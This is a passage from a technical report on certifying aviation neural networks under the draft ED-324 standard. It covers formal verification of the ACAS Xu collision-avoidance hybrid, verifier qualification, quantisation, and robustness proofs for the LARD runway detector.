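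g(Z; X) = maxᵢ max(fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z)),

where fᵢ is an output and lᵢ and uᵢ are its permitted limits. The network is stable at X if g is never positive for any nearby Z.

About 45% of the 1,000 test points failed. Adversarial attacks found all of these failures, but slower methods were needed to prove that the remaining points were stable. Ducoffe also used a verifier's bounds during training, which reduced the success rate of attacks by 5–10% on the five most problematic outputs. A verifier may therefore be useful to a network's designers long before they need certification evidence.

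The draft process does not require proofs. Cofer suggests that developers of a simple network could justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Cofer also suggests rounding every input to a value in the training set, which limits or removes the problem of generalisation. For a network like those of ACAS Xu, testing a grid with a hundred values per input takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which an ordinary computer can finish in a day. If the onboard system passes only grid points to the network, this test is exhaustive and no proof is necessary. The drawback is that the advisory can jump when an input crosses from one grid value to the next.

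Proofs are also less important at level D. Cofer describes certification at that level as black-box testing against requirements, with nothing that addresses unintended functions. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) aims to apply the existing rules to such systems without waiting for new ones. Collins Aerospace has already agreed with the FAA on a method for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Its submission described the network, its ODD, the data and the training, and included test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof in the submission.

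Under ED-324, a verifier's proof is therefore most likely to count first at level C. This is awkward because proofs work best on small networks with a few physical inputs, regardless of how serious a failure would be. In 2023, Cofer proposed allowing such networks up to level A if they went through a full assurance process. The committee limited the first issue to level C, which excludes these networks from levels A and B however strong the proof.

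### ForMuLA: a trial on aircraft bearings

The most direct official study of this question is ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), an April 2023 report by Collins Aerospace and EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Its test case was a deep neural network that estimates how long the mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error has less immediate consequences than one in a flight control system. The networks in the Collins benchmark at VNN-COMP come from the same use case.

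The project mapped possible uses of formal methods to EASA's objectives for machine learning. It used statistical methods to check the quality of the data, then verified stability, robustness and monotonicity. A monotonic estimate moves in only one direction as a given input rises. For example, an engineer may require that a stronger sign of wear never increase a bearing's predicted life. Unlike local robustness, this requirement comes from knowledge of how bearings fail.

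EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. ForMuLA recommends no specific tool, so it gives PyRAT no official advantage or disadvantage.

MLEAP was a two-year research project on how applicants could satisfy the objectives for machine learning set by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA gave the work to three French organisations: Airbus Protect, the national testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. The project studied generalisation, data and robustness, the areas where EASA's objectives most needed practical methods.

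Much of the public support for formal methods in this standard comes from Collins. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov, another Collins researcher, expects formal methods to play a large role. Collins's opinion is valuable because the company has tested the methods on real products. But ForMuLA is a single moderate case with an expert team, and it does not show that an ordinary supplier could do the same at reasonable cost.

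### Can a stable network still be wrong?

Critics of local robustness can point to a collision avoidance network that always answers "clear of conflict." Its output never changes, so it would pass every local robustness check, but it would never turn the aircraft away from a hazard.

The standard addresses this partly by separating validation, which means checking that the requirements are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose, from verification, which means checking that the model meets them. A proof is part of verification and cannot make up for a failure in validation. The manufacturer must also measure the model's performance on independent data, which would immediately expose the network that never turns.

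This answer is correct but leaves the hardest work to human review. For collision avoidance, reviewers can check a requirement against physics, pilots' experience or a lookup table. They have nothing comparable for a network that reads camera images, and a proof about small changes in pixels does little to make up for that.

A better use of verifiers is to check intended behaviour directly. Cofer describes a study that did this for a Boeing collision avoidance network, using the verifier Marabou. As intended, the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Local robustness checks might not have revealed this failure.

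Local proofs can also contribute to a guarantee of accuracy. Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a Collins method for bounding the generalisation error with mathematical certainty instead of statistical confidence. A simple version of the idea starts from a test point x₀ where the correct answer f(x₀) is known. For any nearby input x,

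|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ |N(x) − N(x₀)| + |N(x₀) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − f(x)|.

Suppose a network's estimate of a bearing's life is wrong by 20 hours at x₀. A verifier proves that the estimate changes by at most 15 hours in the neighbourhood of x₀, and engineers know from physics that the true life changes by at most 10. The error is then at most 45 hours throughout the neighbourhood.

The manufacturer needs enough test points for their neighbourhoods to cover the whole ODD. With ten intervals per input, five inputs require 100,000 neighbourhoods, which is feasible for a small network, but Ducoffe's 216 inputs would require 10²¹⁶. The argument also depends on the engineers being right about how fast the true answer can change. It meets the objection for small systems with well-understood physics, but offers little to the designers of image networks.

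### What EASA and the FAA want

ED-324 is voluntary guidance until an authority recognises it as a way to satisfy its rules. EASA has set out its own expectations in a series of concept papers. The second, from March 2024, covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Its objectives cover data, training and verification, including one for measurable bounds on how well a model generalises. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA is exploring formal analysis of networks as one acceptable means of compliance. Like the committee, EASA will not initially accept machine learning at levels A and B.

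EASA published a draft of the third version of its guidance on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to symbolic AI, and to advanced automation with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). ED-324 is therefore narrower than the draft guidance.

EASA is developing binding rules separately from the standard. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

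EASA worries that ED-324 will arrive too late to support these rules. For now, the agency can set special conditions for individual projects, based on the concept papers. A manufacturer does not have to wait for the standard, but it has to negotiate how much a proof counts in each case.

The FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the model that ends up on the aircraft. It wants applicants to provide evidence about characteristics of the deployed system, such as its precision, expected error and sensitivity to changes in the input. This criticism strengthens the case for verifiers, since a proof applies to the finished network however it was developed. PyRAT already computes something close to a bound on sensitivity.

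### Qualifying the verifier

If a manufacturer skips a test because PyRAT has proved a property, a bug in PyRAT could let a dangerous error through. Aviation authorities therefore require engineers who rely on a tool's output without checking it to qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be trusted for a particular job. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its results. Otherwise, it needs qualification to a degree that matches the risk.

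An unqualified verifier is good enough for finding counterexamples, which engineers can check themselves, but not for proofs. Running a second verifier through CAISAR would add confidence, but a mistake in the specification or its translation could affect both tools. If verifiers start to produce independently checkable proofs, manufacturers could qualify a small proof checker instead of the whole verifier.

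Qualifying the tool need not be very demanding at software level C. DO-330, the companion to DO-178C on tools, has five qualification levels, and the lightest would normally apply to a tool that can miss an error but cannot insert one into the aircraft's software. The manufacturer has to state what it needs the tool to do and test that the tool does it in the environment where engineers will use it. At software levels A and B, a stricter qualification level applies if the manufacturer also uses the tool's results to justify dropping other checks. The manufacturer then needs evidence about how the tool was developed, which for closed-source PyRAT would have to come from the CEA.

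Neither EASA's 2026 paper nor the committee's slides name a neural network verifier that a manufacturer has qualified. The final ED-324 does not exist yet, so no verifier can have been qualified under it. A project could qualify one under special conditions agreed with an authority, but the qualification would cover only that use. A new version of the verifier would require an assessment of the changes and probably new tests. An aircraft programme therefore has reason to keep one version for years, while PyRAT's developers have extended their verifier for every recent competition.

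## Airbus and the hybrid collision avoidance system

Airbus and its French partners have tried to replace most of the ACAS Xu lookup table with neural networks while keeping the table's decisions. In their hybrid design, verifiers compare the networks with the table before installation. In flight, the system uses the networks where the verifiers proved agreement and a stored extract of the table everywhere else. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes this design and how a manufacturer could argue for its certification. The team included Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus and Claire Pagetti of ONERA.

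In *DEEL certification workgroup*, Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)" for such an argument, because the table already defines correct behaviour.

### What the networks save and what they get wrong

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, a study from ONERA and the aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, count five tables of 944 MB, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers

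10 × 12 × 12 × 41 × 39 × 39 ≈ 90 million

situations and stores a score for every advisory. All five take up about 4.7 GB. By comparison, the latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a German study of the same hybrid idea.

A standard ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and constants. At four bytes each, that is 53 kB per network and 2.4 MB for all 45, which agrees with the "less than 3 MB" in the Reluplex paper. The published sizes for the hybrid are much larger. Damour and colleagues give 150 MB for the original 45 networks, and Christensen and colleagues give 122 MB and 218 MB for the two best sets that the French team trained itself. These figures probably include more than the bare weights of 45 networks. Even the largest set would fit into 512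 MB, but it would reduce memory use by a factor of about 20, compared with more than 1,000 for the bare weights.

The French team's own networks matched the table's advisory in only 95.4% and 95.8% of situations, although the team had trained them on the entire table and tested them on the same data. Testing on the training data is normally bad practice, but it is appropriate here because the networks are meant to memorise the table.

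These averages overstate how well the networks handle difficult situations, because most of the table is easy. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the advisories are "clear of conflict". Below 5,000 feet, only 15% are, and the score for "clear of conflict" can jump from 0 to 15,000 within a short distance, which is hard for a small network to reproduce. Boniol and colleagues found that five of the original networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of the situations where no turn was needed, but in only 57% to 70% of those where the table required one.

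Part of that gap may come from differences between the tables. The original networks were trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu logic, according to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), while Boniol and colleagues use the 2020 standard. The result is still a serious reason to be wary of relying on average accuracy.

### How the hybrid works

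The table lists scores only at certain grid values of each input. Neighbouring grid values form the edges of a box, so with three inputs a box has eight corners, each with an advisory from the table. The advisories at the corners are the ones allowed inside the box. Damour and colleagues require, for every box l, that

decisions NN(l) ⊆ decisions LUT(l),

where NN is the network and LUT the lookup table. If all eight corners advise a strong left turn, the network must advise a strong left turn everywhere in the box. If some corners advise a weak left turn instead, the network may choose either. In 87% of the boxes, the table allows only one advisory.

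On the ground, the verifiers check every box. Boxes without a proof go into the "safety net", which stores their limits and the matching table entries. In flight, a module checks whether the current situation lies in one of these boxes. If it does, the system uses the table entry. Otherwise, it runs the network.

Here is one box worked through with invented numbers. The inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to it and its heading. Let a, b and c give their positions within the box, each running from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other. Some corners of the table advise a weak left turn and the others a strong left turn. Suppose the verifier has found that the network computes these scores in the box:

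- clear of conflict: 800 − 100a + 50b
- weak left: 400 + 60a − 40b + 20c
- strong left: 420 − 80a + 30c
- weak right: 700 + 50a + 90b
- strong right: 900 + 40b

The lowest score wins. To pass, the network must never choose clear of conflict or a right turn. Compare each of these with weak left:

clear of conflict − weak left = 400 − 160a + 90b − 20c ≥ 130,

weak right − weak left = 300 − 10a + 130b − 20c ≥ 140,

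strong right − weak left = 500 − 60a + 80b − 20c ≥ 340.

All three differences are positive throughout the box, so weak left always ranks above the forbidden advisories. Strong left may sometimes rank above weak left, but the table allows that too. The verifier has therefore proved that the network never selects a forbidden advisory in this box, and the aircraft can use the network there.

If the constant in the weak right score is 500 instead of 700, then at a = 0, b = −1 and c = 0, weak right scores 410, strong left 420 and weak left 440. The network would turn the aircraft right where the table permits only left turns, so this box goes into the safety net.

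With a constant of 550, weak right can beat weak left in one part of the box and strong left in another, but it never beats both at the same point. The network is therefore correct, but comparing weak right with one left turn at a time cannot prove it, so this kind of box needs a slower, exact method.

### What the verifiers proved

The team first checked every box with DeepPoly, a fast verifier based on abstract interpretation, then used two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes that DeepPoly had left unresolved. For each type of network, DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes and the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly did well where the advisories' scores were far apart, while most of the hard boxes were in the regions where the aircraft has to turn.

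The number of boxes that failed can be roughly estimated from the published sizes of the safety net. Damour and colleagues store a lower and an upper limit for each of the three inputs, and each limit takes four bytes, so a box takes 24 bytes. There were 304,000 boxes. For the team's own networks, however, Damour and colleagues' figures differ from those in Christensen and colleagues' account of the same study.

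| Networks | Safety net, Damour and colleagues | Share of boxes that failed | Safety net, Christensen and colleagues | Share of boxes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from the Reluplex work | 974 kB | 13% | not given | |
| Retrained, layers of equal width | 4.1 kB | 0.06% | 162 kB | 2.2% |
| Retrained, narrowing layers | 4.0 kB | 0.05% | 39 kB | 0.5% |

In both accounts, the verifiers proved about 98% or more of the boxes for the retrained networks, and retraining removed most failures. The safety net takes up almost no memory.

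These results cover only a small part of the problem. The team fixed the time until loss of vertical separation at zero and the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. It argued that these speeds are the worst case "most of the time", but a proof for all speeds would require them to always be the worst case. The standard grid has 12 values for each speed, which form 11 intervals, so covering all speeds would take 11 × 11 = 121 times as many boxes, or about 36.8 million. At the same pace, the exact solvers would need 8 to 10 months, and longer if other values of the vertical separation time were included. This is feasible because the boxes are independent and can be checked on many machines at once, and because newer verifiers are much faster than Reluplex.

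Christensen and colleagues run each network on every grid point, without using a solver, and store all the points where it is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point before using the network or the stored points, an idea that Cofer also suggested for certification. Their horizontal system takes up 4.76 MiB and gets 99.65% of its answers from the networks. The vertical system takes up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it table entries, though the researchers estimate that a simpler storage format would reduce this to 20 MiB.

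This is easier to check than a proof over boxes, but the guarantee applies only to the rounded inputs. The systems are also simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, and the horizontal one fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that a realistic grid would have roughly 10,000 times as many points per network, so 4.76 MiB is a poor guide to the size of a product.

### An exact alternative without a network

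Boniol and colleagues object to the hybrid on the more basic ground that the table can be compressed without errors. They use binary decision diagrams, which turn a table into a chain of yes-or-no questions. Each situation becomes a string of 30 bits, and the diagram checks one bit at a time until it reaches an advisory. Where two branches would continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation once. The ACAS Xu table contains many such repeats because large regions of it have a single advisory.

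The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of its questions. For the table whose previous advisory is strong right, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The compiled programs take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table and 11.9 MB for all five, and the researchers checked the generated code against every table entry. On four small embedded boards, a decision took 3 to 7 microseconds on average with the diagrams and 72 to 514 with a network. Both are far below the one second ACAS Xu has for each decision, so the diagrams' exactness matters more than their speed.

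For a single intruder, the diagram seems better than the hybrid. It reproduces the table at every grid point, needs no neural network verifier and avoids the special rules for machine learning. However, it discards the scores, which ACAS Xu uses to choose an advisory when one intruder calls for a left turn and another for a right. Storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and a much larger diagram. The hybrid has a similar gap, since its proofs cover only the winning advisory and do not show that the network's scores are accurate enough to combine.

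### PyRAT and quantised networks

The 2021 tests did not use PyRAT, but CEA-List now names Airbus as a client and describes the use case as the safety of an embedded neural network for drone collision avoidance. Lemesle and colleagues take their ACAS Xu requirement from the hybrid study. PyRAT has its own version of DeepPoly and can split undecided boxes, so it alone could handle the quick first pass and many of the harder boxes.

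The CEA also had to handle quantised networks. A small onboard computer may store numbers as int8, whole numbers from −128 to 127, because they take a quarter of the memory of ordinary 32-bit numbers. To convert a value, the software divides it by a fixed step size and rounds the result. Rounding slightly changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the quantised one.

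Rounding is awkward for a verifier because its graph is a staircase. PyRAT distinguishes two cases. If the whole range of a value x falls on one stair, the result is a constant and PyRAT loses nothing. Otherwise PyRAT uses

y = x + 0.5e′,

where e′ is a new noise symbol between −1 and 1. Rounding to the nearest whole number never moves a value by more than 0.5, so this always contains the true result. For example, x = 2.2 + 0.1e lies between 2.1 and 2.3 and always rounds to 2. But x = 2.4 + 0.3e can round to either 2 or 3, and PyRAT's formula gives the range [1.6, 3.2].

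The extra width accumulates across a neuron's inputs. If a neuron has 50 inputs, each off by up to half a step, and weights of about 0.2, its sum can be off by 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 steps. Most of the rounding errors cancel in practice, but a proof must cover the worst combination. PyRAT will therefore leave more boxes undecided for a quantised network than for the original, so the safety net will grow.

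This support is fairly new. After the 2024 competition, CEA-List still described adapting PyRAT to embedded quantised networks as future work, although the PyRAT paper from that autumn already contains the formula above.

### From the trained model to onboard code

*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) identifies "semantics preservation" as the main objective of ED-324 for implementation, meaning that the trained model must keep its behaviour on the final hardware. The usual software for deploying networks is designed for ease of use and speed, and may change that behaviour by reordering additions or merging operations.

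The fixed model description that ED-324 calls for should prevent this. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, call it the Machine Learning Model Description and distinguish it from the model itself in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. In principle, the description should specify the order of the additions, the number formats and what happens when a value is too large to store.

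ONERA's programme for a workshop on embedded AI includes a talk by Eric Jenn of IRT Saint Exupéry on an exact implementation of ACAS Xu under ED-324. An exact implementation produces the same outputs as the description, bit for bit. Gabreau and colleagues covered the same subject in a 2024 paper. Augustin Lemesle of the CEA also spoke at the workshop, about formally verifying an embedded ACAS Xu network.

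ACETONE, a code generator that Carle, Gauffriau and Pagetti developed with colleagues in Toulouse, can turn the description of a trained network into C code for the aircraft's computer while preserving the network's behaviour. Engineers can trace the code to the description, as DO-178C requires for ordinary software. *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (De Albuquerque, 2023) lists ACAS Xu among the test cases and an Arm Cortex-A15 as the processor. Another tool, OTAWA, then analyses the compiled program to calculate an upper limit on its running time. Networks suit this analysis well because they perform the same operations whatever the input, and an ACAS Xu network always takes 13,000 multiplications.

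Five 32-bit inputs have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, which is too many to test. To show that the code is exact, engineers therefore have to combine tests with an argument that each piece of code performs the operation in the description, in the same order and with the same rounding. If the system rounds its inputs to the grid, however, there are only about 90 million situations per table, and engineers can easily compare the outputs for all of them.

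Quantisation makes the proof about the network harder, but it simplifies the proof about the code because sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order unless they overflow. A neuron with 50 inputs adds up 50 products of at most 128 × 128, so the total is at most 819,200, which fits easily into a 32-bit number. The engineers then only have to specify how the code rounds between layers.

If the code is not exact, a margin in the proofs can allow for the difference, as with rounding errors. In the example box above, the smallest difference between a forbidden advisory and weak left was 130. If the onboard code changes each score by less than 65, the forbidden advisories are still not chosen. But this requires proving a limit on the differences and checking the margin of every box.

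EASA asks the manufacturer to verify the trained model against the requirements (objective LM-10) and to do the same for the implemented model (IMP-11). If the two models are identical bit for bit, most of the evidence for LM-10 also counts for IMP-11. Christensen and colleagues argue that a hybrid can meet both objectives, as well as LM-04 on generalisation, because it has no errors on the grid.

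### Is the table right?

The hybrid's certification case depends on the table. Damour and colleagues present the case as a structured argument with about 120 elements, in which each claim has evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. Because the table is part of a recognised standard, a network that agrees with it needs no further definition of good behaviour. The researchers preferred agreement with the table to the ten standard properties, which they considered insufficient for certification and not explicitly linked to the avoidance standard. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) develops the argument further under the draft of ED-324.

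However, the hybrid also copies the table's mistakes. Boniol and colleagues used their decision diagrams to test the ten properties on the tables and found that four fail for at least some previous advisories. For each failure, they gave a specific situation where it occurs and confirmed it in the original table.

Some of these failures are less worrying than others. Properties 1 and 2 concern the score of "clear of conflict", and the diagrams contain no scores, so the researchers must have tested a version based on the advisory alone. Properties 5 and 7 concern advisories and fail for two tables each, but Katz and colleagues had stated both only for cases in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the table for those cases satisfies them. The failures occur when the aircraft is already turning, when continuing or strengthening the turn may be sensible. Someone with knowledge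 of flight operations has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

The table also doesn't define scores between its grid points. Boniol and colleagues describe a system that uses the nearest grid point, while Christensen and colleagues write that the original implementations interpolate the scores. The choice can change the advisory, which is the one with the lowest score. Suppose that at one grid point clear of conflict scores 0, weak left 4 and strong left 10, and that at the next one they score 10, 4 and 0. The first point advises clear of conflict and the second strong left, but halfway between them interpolation gives 5, 4 and 5, so the advisory is weak left. The hybrid's rule allows only the advisories at the corners of a box, so it would reject a network that copied the interpolated table perfectly. This errs on the side of using the table, but it shows that "the same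 as the table" is imprecise unless the method for reading between grid points is specified.

*Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, a concept paper from the state-funded French project DeepGreen, proposes learning a better policy instead of compressing the existing one. The original policy considers a single intruder, and the new one would consider several. The new policy might well be safer, but nobody could verify it by comparing it with the original table, because the two are supposed to differ.

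### From single decisions to whole encounters

A network that passes every check on single decisions can still fail to prevent a collision. For example, the table allows both left and right turns near the boundary between them. If the network alternates between weak left and weak right every second, the aircraft turns 1.5 degrees one way and then 1.5 degrees back. After ten seconds it is flying in its original direction, whereas a steady weak turn would have changed its heading by 15 degrees. ACAS Xu takes the previous advisory into account partly to avoid such reversals, but checking each box separately does not prove that this works.

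Because the hybrid may choose between corner advisories, it matches the table only approximately, and existing simulations of the table do not exactly describe how encounters would unfold with the hybrid. Damour and colleagues therefore also compare the two systems in simulated encounters.

Closed-loop verification covers the whole encounter. It starts from a set of possible positions and speeds for both aircraft and works out which advisories the networks can give for that set. It then calculates everywhere the aircraft could be one second later and repeats the process until the encounter ends. If none of these sets includes a collision, no collision can occur from any of the starting positions, provided the model of the aircraft's motion is right. The analysis is difficult because the sets keep growing. When a set allows two advisories, the analysis has to follow both, and if this happens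 every second for 20 seconds, there are about a million branches.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) applies this approach to the ACAS Xu networks to try to prove that no near mid-air collision can happen, whatever the initial state of the two aircraft. The French researchers combined guaranteed simulation of the aircraft with abstract interpretation of the networks, and divided the initial states into small groups to analyse in parallel. Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues later built a similar loop in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, using nnenum and a tool that tracks the aircraft's motion.

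Bak and Tran, whom Boniol and colleagues cite, concluded in 2022 that the original networks, a neural compression of the early ACAS Xu prototype, are unsafe. They found collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. Proofs of the ten properties were therefore never evidence that the system as a whole avoids collisions. The hybrid may still be safe, because it would replace many of the faulty decisions with table entries.

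A more promising approach is to show that the whole encounter is safe by checking a property of single decisions. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer start from a mathematical proof about the vehicles' motion that establishes an "envelope", a set of actions that keep the system safe indefinitely. A verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses an action from the envelope.

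For a head-on encounter, suppose the aircraft needs 20 seconds to turn out of the way, the two approach each other at 852 feet per second, and they must stay 500 feet apart. The system decides once per second, so it has to start turning while the distance is still at least

852 × (20 + 1) + 500 = 18,392 feet.

The envelope therefore excludes "clear of conflict" at any shorter distance until the danger has passed. This is a property of inputs and outputs, which PyRAT can check. But the system's safety now also depends on assumptions about how fast the aircraft turns and what the intruder does.

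Proofs of this kind usually assume that the network's calculations are exact. Teuber (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extends them to account for small errors in the sensors, the controls and the computer's arithmetic. Such errors matter over a whole flight because one too small to affect a single decision could still push the aircraft out of the region that the original proof covers.

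### Has it flown?

No published account reports that the French hybrid has flown or been certified. In 2021 its designers still planned to put it on an embedded board, and later work on code generation addresses that step. NASA evaluated an earlier version of ACAS Xu, not the hybrid, with data from a flight test of scripted encounters.

The first issue of ED-324 may not help the hybrid either. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong ACAS X advisory could be catastrophic, but the draft covers machine learning only up to level C. The safety net does not get around this limit by itself, because it takes over only in the boxes that failed verification. In all the others, nothing on board checks the network's answer. A manufacturer would have to persuade the authority that the proofs made on the ground are enough, or install a compressed table with no neural network.

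## Runway detection: Airbus, ONERA and the Toulouse institutes

A camera-based landing system has to find the runway in an image, and no lookup table gives the right answer for every image a camera could take. Airbus, ONERA and IRT Saint Exupéry have worked together on this problem, and some of their researchers, including Gauffriau and Pagetti, also worked on the collision avoidance hybrid. So far they have proved only that a small detector stays stable when individual images change very slightly.

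*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) explains that automatic landing is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle, so crews use it only in bad weather. In good visibility the pilot still has to see the runway, and a camera system could help, especially if airlines one day fly with a single pilot.

The proposed system has three stages. One network draws a box around the runway, a second finds the runway's corners in the cropped image, and the system then calculates the aircraft's position using ordinary geometry. The French verification work concerns the first stage.

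### The LARD images

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is an open dataset that the three organisations released in 2023 with the engineering company Scalian. It has 14,433 training images of 32 runways. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings.

The synthetic images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery from any camera position. The researchers picked positions inside a cone that extends 3 nautical miles from the runway. They knew the coordinates of the camera and the runway's corners, so software could calculate where each corner appears in the image. Marking a runway's corners once is therefore enough to label any number of views of it.

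Thales and the French defense procurement agency, DGA, joined the work on the successor dataset, described in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026). The dataset contains about 110,000 images of 260 airports from five sources, including two flight simulators. These sources place the same runway a few metres apart, enough to make a label unusable. The researchers corrected the coordinates for each source with the help of a network trained on 500 hand-labelled images. Errors by that network could end up in the labels, which a verifier would treat as correct.

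Detectors also learn features specific to the source of their training images. One trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other four sources, while training on all five gave the best average. A proof about a synthetic image may therefore be weak evidence of how a detector handles a real one. Airbus has much more real footage than LARD contains. According to *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Airbus's ATTOL project collected video from 400 flights, which the company now uses to develop several vision functions.

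### When is a box right?

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, set out to verify the first stage. The work belongs to a doctoral project that ONERA and Airbus supervise jointly, as Cohen (2023), in *PhD lightning talk*, shows. The researchers measure a detection by its "intersection over union" (IoU). If b is the network's box and g is the true one,

IoU(b, g) = area(b ∩ g) / (area(b) + area(g) − area(b ∩ g)).

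Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. If the boxes have areas of 6 and 9 and share an area of 1, the IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14.

The property holds if the IoU between the predicted and true boxes stays at or above a threshold t for every permitted change to one image. The true box stays fixed because changes in lighting do not move the runway. Unlike local robustness, this property compares the network's output with the correct answer, so a detector that is stable but wrong fails.

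Cohen and colleagues used an IoU threshold of t = 0.5, which is lenient. A box that covers exactly the near half of the true one passes, but the crop sent to the second network then leaves out the far corners unless the system adds a generous margin. A standard YOLOv8 detector in LARD 2.0 had an average precision of 0.97 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.81 at 0.75. Cohen and colleagues leave open which threshold a landing system needs, and at what distance.

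### From corners to overlap

The method first uses an existing verifier to calculate an interval for the position of each edge of the network's box. It then turns these intervals into bounds on the IoU.

Suppose the true box runs from 10 to 20 in both directions, so its area is 100. The verifier bounds the left and bottom edges of the network's box to [9, 11] and the right and top edges to [19, 21].

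The naive way is to apply interval arithmetic to each part of the formula:

- The overlap is between 8 and 10 wide and equally high, so its area is in [64, 100].
- The network's box is between 8 and 12 wide and equally high, so its area is in [64, 144].
- The union is 100 + [64, 144] − [64, 100] = [64, 180].

The lowest possible IoU then appears to be 64/180 ≈ 0.36, and the proof fails. But this bound combines the largest box with the smallest overlap, and no single box has both. The calculation ignores the dependence between box size and overlap, just as it ignored the dependence between the two terms when x − x came out as [−2, 2].

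Cohen and colleagues avoid it by observing that moving any one edge closer to its true position never lowers the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The worst box must therefore have every edge at one end of its interval, so only 2⁴ = 16 boxes need checking. In the example, the smallest box gives 64/100 = 0.64, the largest gives 100/144 ≈ 0.69, and a box shifted by 1 in both directions gives 81/119 ≈ 0.68. The minimum over all 16 is 0.64, so the property holds.

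This bound is exact for the given intervals, but it can be worse than the network's actual worst case because the first step treats the four edges as independent.

### What the researchers proved

The runway network takes colour images of 256 by 256 pixels and has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its dimensions imply about 17 million weights and 918,000 ReLUs, roughly 3,000 times as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network. It outputs only one bounding box. Cohen and colleagues tested it on 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík airport in clear weather, taken between 0.33 and 1.08 nautical miles from the runway.

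They considered three kinds of change: independent noise on every pixel, a shift in the brightness of the whole image, and a change in its contrast. The table gives the share of images for which they proved an IoU of at least 0.5 using CROWN, the most precise of their three methods for the first step.

| Change | Size | Proved, naive IoU bounds | Proved, exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
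| Noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The sample is small. The percentages for noise and brightness match a total of 36 images, not 40, so 97.2% means 35 of 36. The percentages for contrast match neither total.

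Both steps need to be precise. When the researchers used plain intervals in the first step, they proved nothing. The exact IoU bounds take longer to compute than the naive ones, but on a 20-core server that time was negligible compared with the time spent bounding the network.

In *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024) ran α,β-CROWN on the same network and got proofs for noise of 0.0001 and counterexamples for noise of 0.01, so the largest noise the detector can withstand on most images is between those two values.

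Distance makes the task harder. On one approach, with a brightness change of only 0.002, the lower bound on the IoU fell to 0.34 when the aircraft was far away. The same error in pixels reduces the IoU more when the box is small. If every edge is 1.5 pixels too far inwards, a runway box of 7 by 10 pixels has an IoU of 0.40, while one of 26 by 27 pixels has 0.79. Cohen and colleagues suggest a safety net, as in the collision avoidance hybrid, or training that takes the bounds into account. But a safety net for landing would need another source of the right answer, such as the pilot or a radio signal, because there is no table to fall back on.

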